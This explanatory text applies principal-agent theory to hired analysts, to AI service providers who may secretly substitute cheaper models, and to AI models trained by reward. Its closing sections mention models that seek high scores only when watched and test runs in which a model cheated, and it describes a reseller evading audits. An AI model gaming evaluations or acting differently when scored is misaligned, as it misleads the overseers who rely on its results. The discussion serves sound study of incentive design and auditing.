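Altruism and attachment to the task are easy to confuse because both can produce careful work for a flat fee. Suppose the client sells the future shop to a stranger at a fixed price before the analyst starts. An analyst who cares only about the client then has no reason to work carefully, but one who likes getting a site right still does. Itoh suggests that either motive could explain the unpaid effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom assume in their model of several tasks.

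All these definitions depend only on how much each person ends up with. Other models include intentions, so that people return kindness and punish unkindness. Itoh uses the simpler approach because it is tractable and often predicts similar behaviour, but he grants that intentions often matter more, particularly when people punish.

### When each cares about the other

Let m_A be what the analyst gets from his own pay and effort, and m_P the client's profit. If each also cares about the other's overall satisfaction, then

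V_A = m_A + αV_P and V_P = m_P + βV_A.

Each definition contains the other. Substituting the second into the first and solving gives

V_A = (m_A + αm_P)/(1 − αβ),

and in the same way V_P = (m_P + βm_A)/(1 − αβ).

The denominator comes from the repeated effect of each person's satisfaction on the other's. If both weights are 0.5, giving the analyst one extra unit raises his satisfaction by 1, which raises hers by 0.5, which raises his by another 0.25, and so on. In total, his rises by 1.33 and hers by 0.67. Each time the effect passes from one person to the other and back, it is multiplied by αβ, so for two people who wish each other well the sum is finite only if αβ is below 1. If both weights were 1, the equations would have no solution unless m_A and m_P added up to zero. If both were 2, the formula would imply that a gift to the analyst reduces both people's satisfaction, which makes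 no sense.

As long as αβ is below 1, the denominator is a positive constant, so the analyst ranks his options as if he were maximising m_A + αm_P. Whether the client cares about him doesn't affect his choices under a given contract, though it may affect hers.

Mutual concern complicates judgements about welfare. Shchetinin (2009), in *Altruism and Career Concerns*, models a worker and a manager who each value the other's material payoff. He shows that the efficient effort is the same as it would be if both were selfish. But if the manager is more altruistic than the worker, paying the worker more always increases their combined satisfaction, even if output doesn't rise.

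### The worked example with an analyst who cares

Suppose the analyst adds θ times the client's net payoff to his utility, measuring her payoff in thousands of dollars as before. Under a flat fee his pay doesn't depend on the outcome, but her payoff does. Fieldwork raises the chance of a success worth 300 by 0.4 and costs him 2 units of utility, so he does it if

0.4 · θ · 300 ≥ 2, or θ ≥ 1/60.

The client doesn't need to see or prove anything, even after the shop opens.

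If the fee has to compensate him for his effort without counting his pleasure in her profit, she pays him 144 and keeps 96, which is the first best. If his pleasure counts too, she can pay less. Suppose he knows that if he refuses, she will hire a selfish analyst for a flat fee and make 20. With θ at 1/60, he would accept a fee of 100 and still do the fieldwork, leaving her with 140. The extra 120 she makes would give him 2 units of utility, exactly offsetting the 2 he loses by doing the fieldwork.

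Jelovac and Kembou Nzale (2017), in *Regulation and Altruism*, argue that the fee should be required to cover the agent's effort. Someone who cares about a cause can often serve it elsewhere, and would rather volunteer than pay to have a job.

A weight of 1/60 implies a lot of goodwill towards a customer, though the number looks small. It is measured in units of the analyst's utility per thousand dollars of the client's money. At a fee of 144, another thousand dollars of his own raises the analyst's utility by about 1/24, so he values a dollar of the client's at 40 cents of his own.

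An analyst who cares less than this needs a bonus as well, and for that the outcome must be verifiable. With s for the fee after a success and f for the fee after a failure, the incentive constraint becomes

(√s − √f) + θ[300 − (s − f)] ≥ 5.

The bonus s − f raises the analyst's utility from his own pay, but it also reduces the client's payoff, which he cares about, so the second effect partly offsets the first. At θ = 1/120, for example, his concern for the client provides 2.5 of the 5 units of utility he needs, and the cheapest bonus that provides the rest is 68. After a success, this bonus adds 3.07 units through his pay and subtracts 0.57 because the client has to pay it.

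| θ | Value to him of a dollar of hers, at a fee of 144 | Fee after success | Fee after failure | Client's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 169 | 64 | 92 |
| 1/240 | 10 cents | 164 | 76 | 93.3 |
| 1/120 | 20 cents | 159 | 91 | 94.5 |
| 1/60 | 40 cents | 144 | 144 | 96 |

Goodwill saves the client at most the risk premium of 4 when a court can verify the outcome. If nobody can observe the outcome, goodwill raises her gain from 20 to 96, but only if the analyst's weight θ is at least 1/60. An analyst with a weight of 1/120 does no more fieldwork for a flat fee than a selfish one. Fieldwork would rise more gradually with θ if the choice of effort were continuous.

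The fees that motivate an analyst who cares about the client's payoff, unlike those that motivate a selfish one, also depend on what a success is worth to the client. If a success were worth 150 instead of 300, the analyst would do the fieldwork for a flat fee only if he valued each dollar she gained at 80 cents or more.

### What the flat fee relies on

The client needs to know whether the analyst's concern is real. A selfish analyst could pretend to care, take 144 and spend two afternoons with the map, and she couldn't catch him if nobody learns how the shop did. At that fee, she makes 96 if the analyst cares and loses 24 if he is pretending. She could instead pay a flat 100 for low effort and make 20, so the higher fee is worthwhile only if the chance that he is sincere is at least 37 per cent.

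Jelovac and Kembou Nzale study this problem in education and health care. In their model, the contract can't depend on effort or the outcome, so pay is a flat sum. Only the agent knows how much she cares about the outcome. The regulator also supplies an input, such as classrooms or hospitals, and could try to separate committed agents from selfish ones by offering different combinations of pay and input. They find that the regulator does better by offering everyone the same contract. Selfish agents then earn a rent, because the pay covers the greater effort of the committed ones.

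A well-meaning agent also has to understand what benefits the principal. If the analyst thinks fieldwork raises the chance of success by 0.2 instead of 0.4, he must care twice as much about the client before he will do it. He may also be wrong about what she wants. In the earlier example, the suburban shop is certain to earn 158, and the station shop is equally likely to earn 427 or nothing. A client with a risk tolerance of 200 who pays a flat 100 would keep 58 from the suburb, but she values the station the same as a guaranteed 16. An analyst who wants to maximize her average wealth will choose the station, even though she would prefer the suburb. Ross's similarity condition used the fee to align their rankings, whereas goodwill aligns them only if he knows her attitude to risk.

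Where the contract still includes a bonus, the client must be willing to withhold it, which is harder if she cares about the analyst. Suppose she is fond enough of him to top up any fee below 81. The contract gives him 64 after a failure, but she raises it to 81, and no court will stop her. The gap between his utilities after a success and a failure is then 13 − 9 = 4, less than the 5 that a selfish analyst needs. If he foresees her generosity, he skips the fieldwork.

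Affection can weaken other incentives too. In Shchetinin's model, a worker whose talent is still unknown works hard early in his career so that employers will think well of him and pay him more later. Concern for his present manager makes him work harder still. But if he expects to work for a friend in future, he values a raise less because the friend would have to pay it. If his talent is uncertain enough and the future matters enough, this second effect outweighs the first, and a more altruistic worker works less hard.

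### Why a concern for fairness usually costs the principal more

Itoh's main result for a single agent goes in the opposite direction from the altruistic example. He assumes that the agent compares his pay with what the principal keeps, that both parties are risk neutral, that pay can't fall below zero, and that refusing the contract is worth nothing to the agent.

Take the earlier case that fits these assumptions, in which fieldwork costs the analyst 44 in money. A selfish analyst needs 110 after a success and nothing after a failure. The client then keeps 190 of the 300, so an inequity-averse analyst would envy her. Let η be his dislike of each dollar by which he is behind. The fee w after a success must then satisfy

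w − η(300 − 2w) ≥ 110.

With η at 0.5, the fee rises to 130 and the client's average gain falls from 152 to 136. The analyst envies the client only after a success, because both get nothing after a failure. Hard work makes success more likely, so the client has to pay him extra to make up for the envy. She never has to offer more than half, however strong his envy, because at that point each gets 150.

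The result still holds if the analyst subtracts the cost of his effort before comparing his payoff with the principal's. Effort then puts him further behind the principal, which makes it even less attractive.

The exception is a status seeker who ends up ahead of the client. Suppose a success is worth only 160, and low effort succeeds with probability 0.3 instead of 0.4. A selfish analyst now needs a payment of 88 after a success, which is more than half. If guilt makes each dollar of his lead feel like a loss of 25 cents, he needs 96. If he enjoys each dollar of his lead as much as an extra 25 cents, he needs only about 85, because the lead is part of his reward.

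This exception is narrow. The principal has to give away more than half the value of every success and still find high effort worth paying for, which is possible only if high effort more than doubles the chance of success. In the worked example, high effort exactly doubles that chance, so the exception can't arise.

Itoh notes separately that a purely altruistic agent benefits the principal. The two findings are consistent, because an altruist is pleased when the principal makes a large profit and an envious agent isn't. Knowing only that an agent cares about the principal's payoff is therefore not enough to predict whether the principal gains or loses.

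#### Sharing as a form of insurance

Englmaier and Wambach (2005), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts under Inequity Aversion*, drop limited liability and let the agent choose any level of effort. Their agent disproportionately dislikes large gaps between his payoff and the principal's, so he wants insurance against variation in the gap, much as a risk-averse agent wants insurance against variation in his pay.

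If an agent who cares about equality doesn't mind risk to his income, and the contract can specify his effort, the best fee rises by exactly half of each extra dollar of profit, which keeps the gap between his income and the principal's constant. If his effort is hidden, his share of each extra dollar lies between a half and one. Selling him the venture would achieve the first best if he were selfish, but it would leave him far behind the principal in bad years and far ahead in good ones. As his concern for equality grows, the best contract approaches an equal split.

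Englmaier and Wambach also find that the principal's profit falls as a risk-neutral agent's concern grows, at least when effort is contractible. So the loss that Itoh found doesn't come only from the rent that limited liability creates.

The informativeness principle also fails in their model. Suppose the shop receives compensation for roadworks, which has nothing to do with the analyst's care. Under the standard contract, this money does not affect his fee. An inequity-averse analyst cares about it because it makes the client richer, so the best contract gives him a share. If his concern for equality is strong enough, the best contract splits the profit and does not use even a reliable log of his site visits.

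Englmaier and Wambach cite some evidence for these predictions. In studies of sharecropping in India and Illinois, 60 to 90 per cent of contracts divided the crop equally. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that chief executives' pay responds as strongly to profits due to luck as to profits in general. Neither pattern is strong evidence of envy or guilt. The worst-case argument of Hurwicz and Shapiro also leads to equal splits, and executives with influence over their boards might be paid for luck even if nobody thinks it fair. Most employees also receive far less than half of any extra profit. Englmaier and Wambach can account for this by choosing a different fair share, but they then need to explain where that share comes from.

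### Concern for co-workers

Agents may care more about their colleagues than about the principal. Ray and Weretka (2024), in *Contracts with Interdependent Preferences*, consider a team of n workers who each put weight α on the utility of every other. In place of the condition on αβ, α(n − 1) must lie between −1 and 1. The best contract pays each worker more when the others do well if the workers like one another, and more when the others do badly if they dislike one another.

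The principal gains from both friendship and rivalry between workers, provided that she doesn't have to pay extra to keep them in the team. She can arrange pay so that a worker's effort helps his friends or hurts his rivals, and this replaces some of the money she would have spent on incentives. She saves nothing in this way when an agent envies her, because the success she wants also makes her richer than the agent.

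Friendship has a stronger effect in large teams because each worker's concern for a colleague includes that colleague's concern for everyone else. With 20 workers and a weight of 4 per cent, a colleague's output affects a worker's pay about 14 per cent as much as his own output does. With a weight of minus 4 per cent, the figure is only 2.3 per cent. But in friendly teams, unlike rival ones, there is a risk that each worker shirks because his pay depends on everyone and he expects the others to shirk.

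### Voluntary bonuses in the laboratory

Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2005), in *Fairness and Contract Design*, tested whether principals do better by relying on fairness or on enforceable incentives. They recruited students in Munich, made half of them principals and half agents, and matched each agent with a different principal in each of ten rounds so that nobody could build a reputation. The agent chose an effort from 1 to 10. Each unit of effort was worth 10 tokens to the principal, and the agent's total cost rose from 0 at the lowest effort to 20 at the highest.

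Principals could offer the following contracts.

- An **incentive contract** set a wage, a required effort and a fine of up to 13 for falling short. Checking cost the principal 10 and worked one time in three. The expected fine was therefore at most 4.33, enough to enforce an effort of 4, which cost the agent 4.
- A **trust contract** paid a fixed wage and asked for effort in return.
- A **bonus contract** paid a wage and announced a bonus for good work, which the principal was free not to pay.

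If everyone were selfish, the principal would earn 26 tokens with the incentive contract and 10 with the other contracts. In some sessions the bonus contract was unavailable.

| | Share of contracts | Principal's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| *Bonus contract unavailable* | | |
| Incentive contract | 69% | −0.9 |
| Trust contract | 31% | −2.4 |
| *All contracts available* | | |
| Bonus contract | Nearly 90% | 27 |
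| Incentive contract | Just over 10% | −9 |
| Trust contract | None | – |

Incentive contracts did poorly partly because principals misused them. In sessions where the bonus was unavailable, 79 of the 135 incentive contracts demanded more effort than the fine could enforce, and principals lost an average of 7.6 tokens on them. They earned an average of 8.6 on the rest, well short of the predicted 26. By the last three rounds, more than 80 per cent of principals in these sessions were choosing incentive contracts.

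The bonus contract worked because enough principals kept their word. They paid nothing for an effort of 1 or 2 and close to 30 for the highest efforts. Each further unit of effort raised the bonus by 2.86 on average, which was more than the agent's cost for that unit up to an effort of 7. An agent who cared only about money should therefore have chosen 7. In the published version, Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2007) conclude that voluntary bonuses beat explicit incentives "when there are some fair-minded players".

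This success is mainly evidence that principals care about agents. The trust contract tested whether agents care about principals, and it did badly. Raising the wage by 10 tokens increased effort by only 0.4 units, so the principal spent 10 tokens to gain 4. An agent who valued the principal's token at just over a fifth of his own would have chosen an effort of 7 under any wage, but average effort at a wage of 20 was below 2. The flat-fee analyst in the worked example needs to value the client's dollar at 40 cents, and few of these students seem to have valued the principal's money nearly that much.

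Fehr and colleagues attribute the difference to who takes the risk. Under a bonus contract the agent moves first and risks only the cost of his effort, while under a trust contract the principal risks the whole wage. Their model of inequity aversion predicts both results. It also predicts that trust contracts should succeed with the payoffs in a 1993 experiment by Fehr, Georg Kirchsteiger and Arno Riedl, where generous wages did work better. So trust contracts don't always fail as they did in Munich, and friends or long-standing colleagues may behave differently from strangers who meet once.

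The experiment is still discouraging for a client who never learns the outcome. She can use a voluntary bonus only if she knows when the agent deserves it, and the principals in Munich saw their agents' effort exactly. Without that knowledge, she is left with the trust contract.

When the principal can see the work but a court can check only part of it, voluntary bonuses look more promising. Fehr and Schmidt (2004), in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, ran an experiment with two tasks, only one of which an enforceable contract could cover. Voluntary bonuses strongly outperformed a piece rate.

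The results of such comparisons depend on which contracts are included. The Munich incentive contract relied on fines, which may have seemed hostile, and principals couldn't offer a share of the revenue. Karakostas, Sonntag and Zizzo (2015) therefore designed an experiment with revenue-sharing, bonus and trust contracts. They point out that sharing revenue reduces the principal's risk and, unlike a fine, doesn't imply distrust.

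### When control reduces goodwill

An agent who works partly out of goodwill may stop doing so if the principal starts to check on him. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in 2006, and Shchetinin summarises their result as showing that a principal's decision to control reduces the agent's motivation. He describes two possible explanations. In a model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, strong incentives reduce the self-respect or reputation that people gain from doing good work unprompted. In a model by Dirk Sliwka, workers infer from strong incentives that dishonesty is normal.

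The same effect may appear in the Munich data. Agents shirked completely under 12 of the 47 accepted contracts whose fines should have made work the better choice. Resentment could explain this, but so could a taste for gambling or a mistake. At an effort of 4, the expected fine exceeded the cost of working by only a third of a token.

Englmaier and Wambach describe cases outside the laboratory in which people who felt cheated retaliated against their employer. In a field experiment by Jerald Greenberg, theft rose significantly in factories that cut wages without giving a good reason. Baseball players whose clubs cut their pay by 20 per cent played worse that season and recovered once they signed for new clubs. These cases concern pay cuts rather than monitoring, but they suggest that goodwill can turn into spite, which is especially dangerous when the principal can't see what the agent does.

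Control strong enough to motivate a selfish agent works without goodwill. Weak controls are more dangerous when they offend a willing agent without constraining a selfish one. Suppose the client requires the analyst to visit at least one site. A selfish analyst makes only one visit. If the rule annoys a committed analyst enough to push his θ below 1/60, he also makes only one, and the client's average gain of 96 under a flat fee of 144 becomes a loss of 24.

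Under full control, using a consultant's test that is right 75 per cent of the time, the client keeps 73.25 before paying for the test, whether or not the analyst cares about her. If she instead trusts him and pays a flat fee of 144, she keeps 96 when he cares about her and loses 24 when he doesn't. If the test were free, she should trust him only if she was at least 81 per cent sure that he cared.

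## Buying work from an AI provider

Instead of hiring an analyst, the client could send the job to a company that sells the output of a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to a written request. The company is then the agent, and its hidden action is which model it runs and how much computation it uses. The report may look much the same whatever the company chooses.

Buying work from an AI provider fits the standard model better than most contracts with human workers do. The provider's effort consists of spending on chips and electricity, so its cost is a sum of money. The provider also answers millions of requests, so bad luck on any one of them matters little and it is close to risk neutral. Limited liability holds because money flows only from the client to the provider. To motivate effort, the client therefore pays a rent rather than a risk premium. The main difference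 from the standard model is that the provider writes the contract. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that this leaves the user with little leverage.

### What a price per token rewards

Providers usually charge a subscription or a price per *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens for a large model that costs $6 to run, and also has a small model that costs $1. It makes $4 per million tokens if it runs the large model and $9 if it secretly runs the small one. A price per token is a flat fee for a text of a given length, so doubling it would add $10 to both profits and the provider would still gain $5 by secretly running the small model.

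*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) describes a provider's substitution of a small model for a large one as moral hazard. The provider could use the small model for only 5 per cent of requests, and the client would attribute the occasional poor answer to the randomness of the output.

It is unclear how often this happens. Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues noted in *Clause for Concern* that nobody had officially acknowledged it, and they thought users could trust a firm like OpenAI to run the model it named. Resellers, which pass requests on to other companies' models, are more suspect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements that found deceptive claims at a meaningful scale among unofficial services.

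A price per token also gives the provider a reason to overstate the number of tokens. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, and the user sees only the text. In an example from Artola Velasco and colleagues, a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider can report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

If the provider had to disclose how probable each token was, the user could challenge an implausible split of the text into tokens. Finding the longest split that still looks plausible would then be computationally hard. But Artola Velasco and colleagues wrote a simple procedure that finds somewhat longer plausible splits and earns the provider more than it costs to run.

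The proposed remedy is to charge by the character. If one way of splitting a word into tokens earned more than another, the provider would report the more expensive one, so every split must cost the same. Single characters are also tokens, so the price of "Dam" must equal the sum of the prices of "D", "a" and "m". At about four characters per token, $2.50 per million characters would bring in as much as $10 per million tokens. However, a padded answer would still earn more than a short one, and the provider would still save money by running a smaller model. The user also could not count the characters in hidden reasoning that the provider bills for.

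An outside auditor can check the token count instead. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) design a test in which the auditor keeps sending requests until the evidence is strong enough. They prove that the test always detects misreporting eventually and has only a small chance of accusing an honest provider.

### What audits can detect

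Finding out which model produced a text is harder. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested the available methods. Much of their work concerned *quantized* models, which store numbers less precisely and so cost less to run.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to tell the quantized model's text from the original's | 49 to 52 per cent correct, where guessing gives 50 |
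| Ask the model what it is | It usually names its family, but gives its size or precision correctly less than 5 per cent of the time |
| Compare many replies with those of a genuine copy | No better than chance once only a fifth of replies come from the quantized model |
| Compare scores on standard problems | Llama 3 70B scored 88.4 per cent on school mathematics and its quantized version 87.5 |
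| Compare the probabilities of individual tokens | A much stronger signal, but 4 of 11 providers disclosed none |
| Run the model on secure hardware that certifies it | The strongest guarantee, at a cost of under 3 per cent of output under heavy load, but the provider has to install it |

Classifiers are more accurate when the substitute is a different model. Earlier work reported about 98 per cent accuracy in telling apart unrelated models and about 80 per cent for larger and smaller models of the same series.

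Substitution is harder to detect when the provider does it only some of the time. If a share π of replies comes from the substitute, the difference between what the client receives and what she ordered is proportional to π, and the number of replies she needs to detect it grows roughly with 1/π². A provider that substitutes one reply in five therefore takes about 25 times as much auditing to detect as one that always substitutes, but it saves only a fifth as much money.

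Miao and colleagues have since made it cheap to detect a provider that always substitutes a different model. Their auditor repeatedly asks the model to pick arbitrarily from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the pattern of choices helps identify the model. They tested 16 models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found high detection rates across all 240 ways of swapping one for another. An audit took 250 requests and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

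The auditor needs a trusted source of the genuine model for comparison. A changed setting can also trigger a false alarm. More seriously, a dishonest reseller might recognise the odd questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues raise the same objection to standard problems.

### Paying for a passed test

The client can instead leave the choice of model to the provider and pay for good answers. Suppose she buys computer code that either passes a set of tests or fails. The better model passes with probability p_H and costs c_H per task, while the cheaper one passes with probability p_L and costs c_L. If she pays t for a pass and nothing for a failure, the provider runs the better model when

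t ≥ (c_H − c_L)/(p_H − p_L).

The same rule set the risk-neutral analyst's payment of 110. The payment t depends on the gap between the pass rates, not on how hard the task is. If the better model costs one cent more and the pass rates are 90 and 80 per cent, t is 10 cents. On a harder task with pass rates of 50 and 25 per cent, t is 4 cents. Saig and colleagues found this pattern with three sizes of Code Llama, a family of coding models. The easier of two sets of programming problems needed the higher payment, because the small models did almost as well on it as the large one.

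The client rarely knows the provider's costs, but she can still write a contract if she knows an upper limit b on what the provider saves by switching to a cheaper model. She replaces the cost difference with b and sets p_L to the highest pass rate among the cheaper models. In the coding study, using these conservative values raised the payment by about 15 per cent.

Many tasks have more than two grades of result, and for these Saig and colleagues prove that the smallest possible top payment is b/(1 − R). R is the lowest total error rate that any test can achieve in telling the better model from the cheaper ones, where the total is the chance of passing a cheaper model plus the chance of failing the better one. When R is close to 1, the scores hardly distinguish the models and the payment becomes very large. For conversations that another model, GPT-4, graded from 1 to 10, the contract with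 the lowest top payment paid nothing for a poor answer, a base rate for most answers, and extra for the best.

These contracts assume that both sides know how often each model earns each score. Saig and colleagues took these frequencies from standard test sets and acknowledge that real requests are more varied. They also assume that the provider only chooses which model to use. A real provider could tune a cheap model to score well with the grader, which would make the score a distorted measure of quality.

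### Inspecting only some answers

Grading an AI's answer well can cost more than the answer itself. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies contracts in which the buyer starts with a cheap check and pays for a closer inspection only after certain results, much as Dye's principal investigates only when output is low.

The cost of inspection can equal the whole gain from the trade. In one of their examples, a good answer is worth 2 to the client. The better model always produces one and costs 1 to run, so the client and provider could share a gain of 1. The cheaper model costs nothing to run and always produces a worthless answer. The cheap check gives the same result for both answers, but an inspection that costs 1 shows which kind the client received. To get a good answer, she has to pay 1 for the inspection and 1 to cover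 the provider's costs, which leaves her with nothing. If she doesn't inspect, the provider runs the cheaper model and she again gets nothing.

In principle, the client could solve this by inspecting at random. If she inspected one answer in a hundred and paid 100 when it was good, she would keep 0.99 on average. But a principal is unlikely to honour such a huge, rare reward, and Saig and colleagues consider two ways to rule it out. The first is to require that an inspected answer never earn more than an uninspected one. The client then has to pay at least 1/p for every good answer, where p is the chance of inspection, so her total cost is at least 1/p + p. This is never less than 2, so she again gains nothing. The second is to assume that she can't commit to a probability of inspection, which also leaves her with nothing in this example. Random inspection does lower the client's costs in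 some other cases, even with these restrictions.

#### Long and short answers

Saig and colleagues' first case study used 805 general questions and three now-outdated OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. The cheap check tested whether an answer had at least 250 characters. In the inspection, which they assumed cost 30 cents, a person judged whether the answer was better than a reference answer from GPT-4. They assumed that an answer judged better was worth $2 to the user.

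| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per answer, in cents | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Share of answers that are short | 21% | 10% | 11% |
| Short answers that beat the reference | 22% | 39% | 46% |
| Long answers that beat the reference | 5% | 44% | 55% |
| Average value to the user | $0.17 | $0.88 | $1.08 |

Paying by length alone can't motivate the provider to run GPT-4o, because the provider could produce the same share of short answers more cheaply by mixing the other two models. Inspecting every answer costs 30 cents per answer, more than the 20 cents that GPT-4o adds over GPT-4o Mini. The best adaptive contract inspects only short answers. It pays $0.47 for a short answer that beats the reference, nothing for a short answer that doesn't, and $0.03 for any long answer. The provider then runs GPT-4o, and the user keeps $1.00 on average, 14 per cent more than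 under the best non-adaptive contract.

That alternative yields about $0.88, which the user gets by accepting GPT-4o Mini and paying almost nothing for it. Under the adaptive contract, the user spends about 8 cents on payments and inspections to get 20 cents of extra value. The advantage remains when inspection costs five times as much or one-fifth as much. It disappears if a good answer is worth too little to justify any inspection, and approaches zero if a good answer is worth so much that the user would inspect everything.

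The contract is also sensitive to small errors. If GPT-4o Mini's short answers beat the reference 41 per cent of the time instead of 39, the provider would earn more by running that model, and the user would be left with about $0.80. The 39 per cent figure comes from only about 80 short answers, so its standard error is around five points. Dütting and colleagues list this sensitivity among the general drawbacks of optimal contracts. Here the user could guard against an error of six points by raising the payment from $0.47 to $0.84, which would cost about two cents more per answer.

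#### Fixing software

The second case study used 500 bug reports and six OpenAI models, of which GPT-5 performed best. The client checks two fixes and then decides whether to check eight more. When checking is cheap, the best contract continues only if both fixes worked. When checking is more expensive, the best contract continues only if both failed, which gives the provider a second chance. GPT-5 succeeds 65 per cent of the time, so it passes both checks in 42 per cent of cases and fails both in 12 per cent. Continuing only after two failures therefore requires far fewer checks. If checking is more expensive still, the client never continues. For one assumed cost per check, the best design was 3 initial checks and 17 further ones.

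The study assumes that the client always wants GPT-5, which cost nearly eight times as much to run as GPT-5 Mini but fixed only slightly more bugs than the smaller model's 60 per cent. To give the provider a reason to use GPT-5, a payment for each working fix would have to average about eleven times what the model costs to run. If the client buys ten fixes together and pays only when all ten work, the average falls to about one and a half times the cost. But GPT-5 would get all ten right only 1.3 per cent of the time, so the provider would almost always receive nothing, with a very large payment on the rare occasions when all ten worked.

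### A buyer who can leave at any time

Businesses often buy AI services with no fixed end date. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that an otherwise sensible contract can fail when the client has the right to quit. If the client pays only for an unbroken run of successes but leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid, so it has no incentive to run anything better than the cheap model.

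Paying for each success does not work if the buyer leaves as soon as one answer succeeds, as someone who wants a single proof might. The provider then receives exactly one payment whichever model it runs, so it chooses the model with the lower cost per success. On one set of coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 per cent, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much to run. Sonnet's cost per success was therefore little more than a third of Opus's, so the provider would choose Sonnet however large the payment.

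Under the contract that Velasevic and colleagues propose, the client pays a fixed sum when she leaves if her results are at least as likely under the better model as under the cheaper one. With these two models, each success multiplies the odds in favour of Sonnet, the cheaper model, by 0.50/0.61 = 0.82, and each failure multiplies them by 0.50/0.39 = 1.28. The client pays if the product of these factors is 1 or less. After ten tasks, this requires at least six successes. If she leaves after her first failure, she pays if at least two successes came before it.

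The sum has to be large enough whatever rule she uses to decide when to leave. The minimum is the largest value, across all such rules, of the extra cost of the better model divided by the distance between the records the two models would produce. She might leave after a single task, so the sum must be at least 6.4 times what Opus costs per task. In that case an honest provider would go unpaid 39 per cent of the time. A more lenient threshold would make this less frequent but require a larger sum.

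Velasevic and colleagues acknowledge that the client, alone or with other buyers, needs enough bargaining power to impose such terms. If she doesn't know the models' success rates, the provider can promise a service level, and she can keep a running tally of the evidence that the provider has fallen short of it.

### Who decides whether it worked

All these contracts assume that both parties can prove the score. Software tests come close, because either party can run them again. But suppose a company sells automated customer service and charges for each complaint it resolves. If the seller decides which complaints count as resolved, it will count them all, while a buyer who decides can save money by rejecting some. They could agree to count a complaint as resolved if the customer doesn't write again within a week, which both can check. But customers who give up also stop writing, so the seller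 would gain by making it tedious to reach a human.

Like the mechanic, the provider may also know better than the client which model a request needs. If it adds a fixed percentage to its costs, it earns more on the expensive model and has a reason to recommend it for everything. The remedies for the mechanic's case apply here too. The provider can charge the same amount above cost for every model if the client can verify which one ran, or a single price for a correct answer if she can only tell when an answer is wrong.

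*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models acted as principals and agents and could choose among incentive, trust and bonus contracts. The models favoured enforceable incentives over trust, whereas the students in Munich overwhelmingly chose voluntary bonuses when they could. More deliberation moved the models closer to what theory predicts for selfish players. The game involved costly effort but no diagnosis, so it is only indirect evidence of whether a model in the mechanic's place would sell an unnecessary gearbox.

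### Which tasks suit these contracts

Performance contracts look most useful to a large buyer with a steady stream of similar tasks, a test that is cheap to run and hard to game, and a wide performance gap between the good model and its substitutes. Routine coding meets the first two conditions fairly well, but the gap can be narrow, as it is between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini. A buyer who gains little from the better model should probably order the cheaper one openly.

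The harder requirement is knowing how each model scores on the buyer's own requests. She needs trusted access to every model the provider might run, and she must repeat the measurements whenever a new one appears. With the same access, she could run an audit. Miao and colleagues' audit costs less than 5 cents in total, while the question-answering contract costs 8 cents per answer. Auditing is therefore the better first choice if she is worried only about substitution. Performance pay is worth its extra cost mainly when the provider can recognise an audit, or when the buyer cares about results rather than which model produced them.

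If a client doesn't know the score distributions but can prove what the work earned her, paying a fixed share of the proceeds is less sensitive to mistakes. The client opening a shop could offer that, but she is buying a single report and won't know the result for a year. Nobody has measured how often either model picks a good site, and the provider will probably have replaced both by the time the shop's accounts are ready.

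## The AI system itself as the agent

The client's fee goes to the provider, not to the language model that writes her report. If the model itself is the agent, something else has to replace the fee. The usual candidate is the *reward*, the score used in *reinforcement learning*. A model produces many answers, a person or a program scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

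*Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes it as a principal–agent problem and lists approaches based on that comparison. In one, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a system works with a person while inferring what she wants.

### Is the reward a fee?

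A model might treat the reward as a worker treats a fee, anticipating it and choosing whatever earns the most. Or the reward might form the model's preferences, so that it keeps its habits after the scoring stops. These two possibilities imply different behavior after training. An analyst whose bonus ends goes back to spending two afternoons with the map. A model that training has made careful keeps reading leases when nobody is scoring it, but a model that has learned to seek high scores may read them only when it expects a score.

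On either account, the reward is only a number, so the developer pays no risk premium and no rent, however much the scores vary. Instead, noisy scores mean that she needs more training runs. Suppose she scores a model's choice of sites with a test that is right 60 per cent of the time. To tell careful work from careless work, she needs about 31 times as many sites as she would if she could see which shops succeeded. That may be feasible, whereas the same test made it unprofitable to motivate the human analyst. More runs will not correct a distorted score, however, and because large rewards cost her nothing, her budget does not limit how hard she can push the model in the wrong direction.

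### The six premises

The standard model's first premise is that both parties can observe the outcome and prove it. This often fails for AI work, even where checking looks easy. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. Counting these runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may understate what it could have done without cheating.

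Automatic tests can be wrong too. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding tasks. At least 59 per cent of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI reported on broken coding tests again in July.

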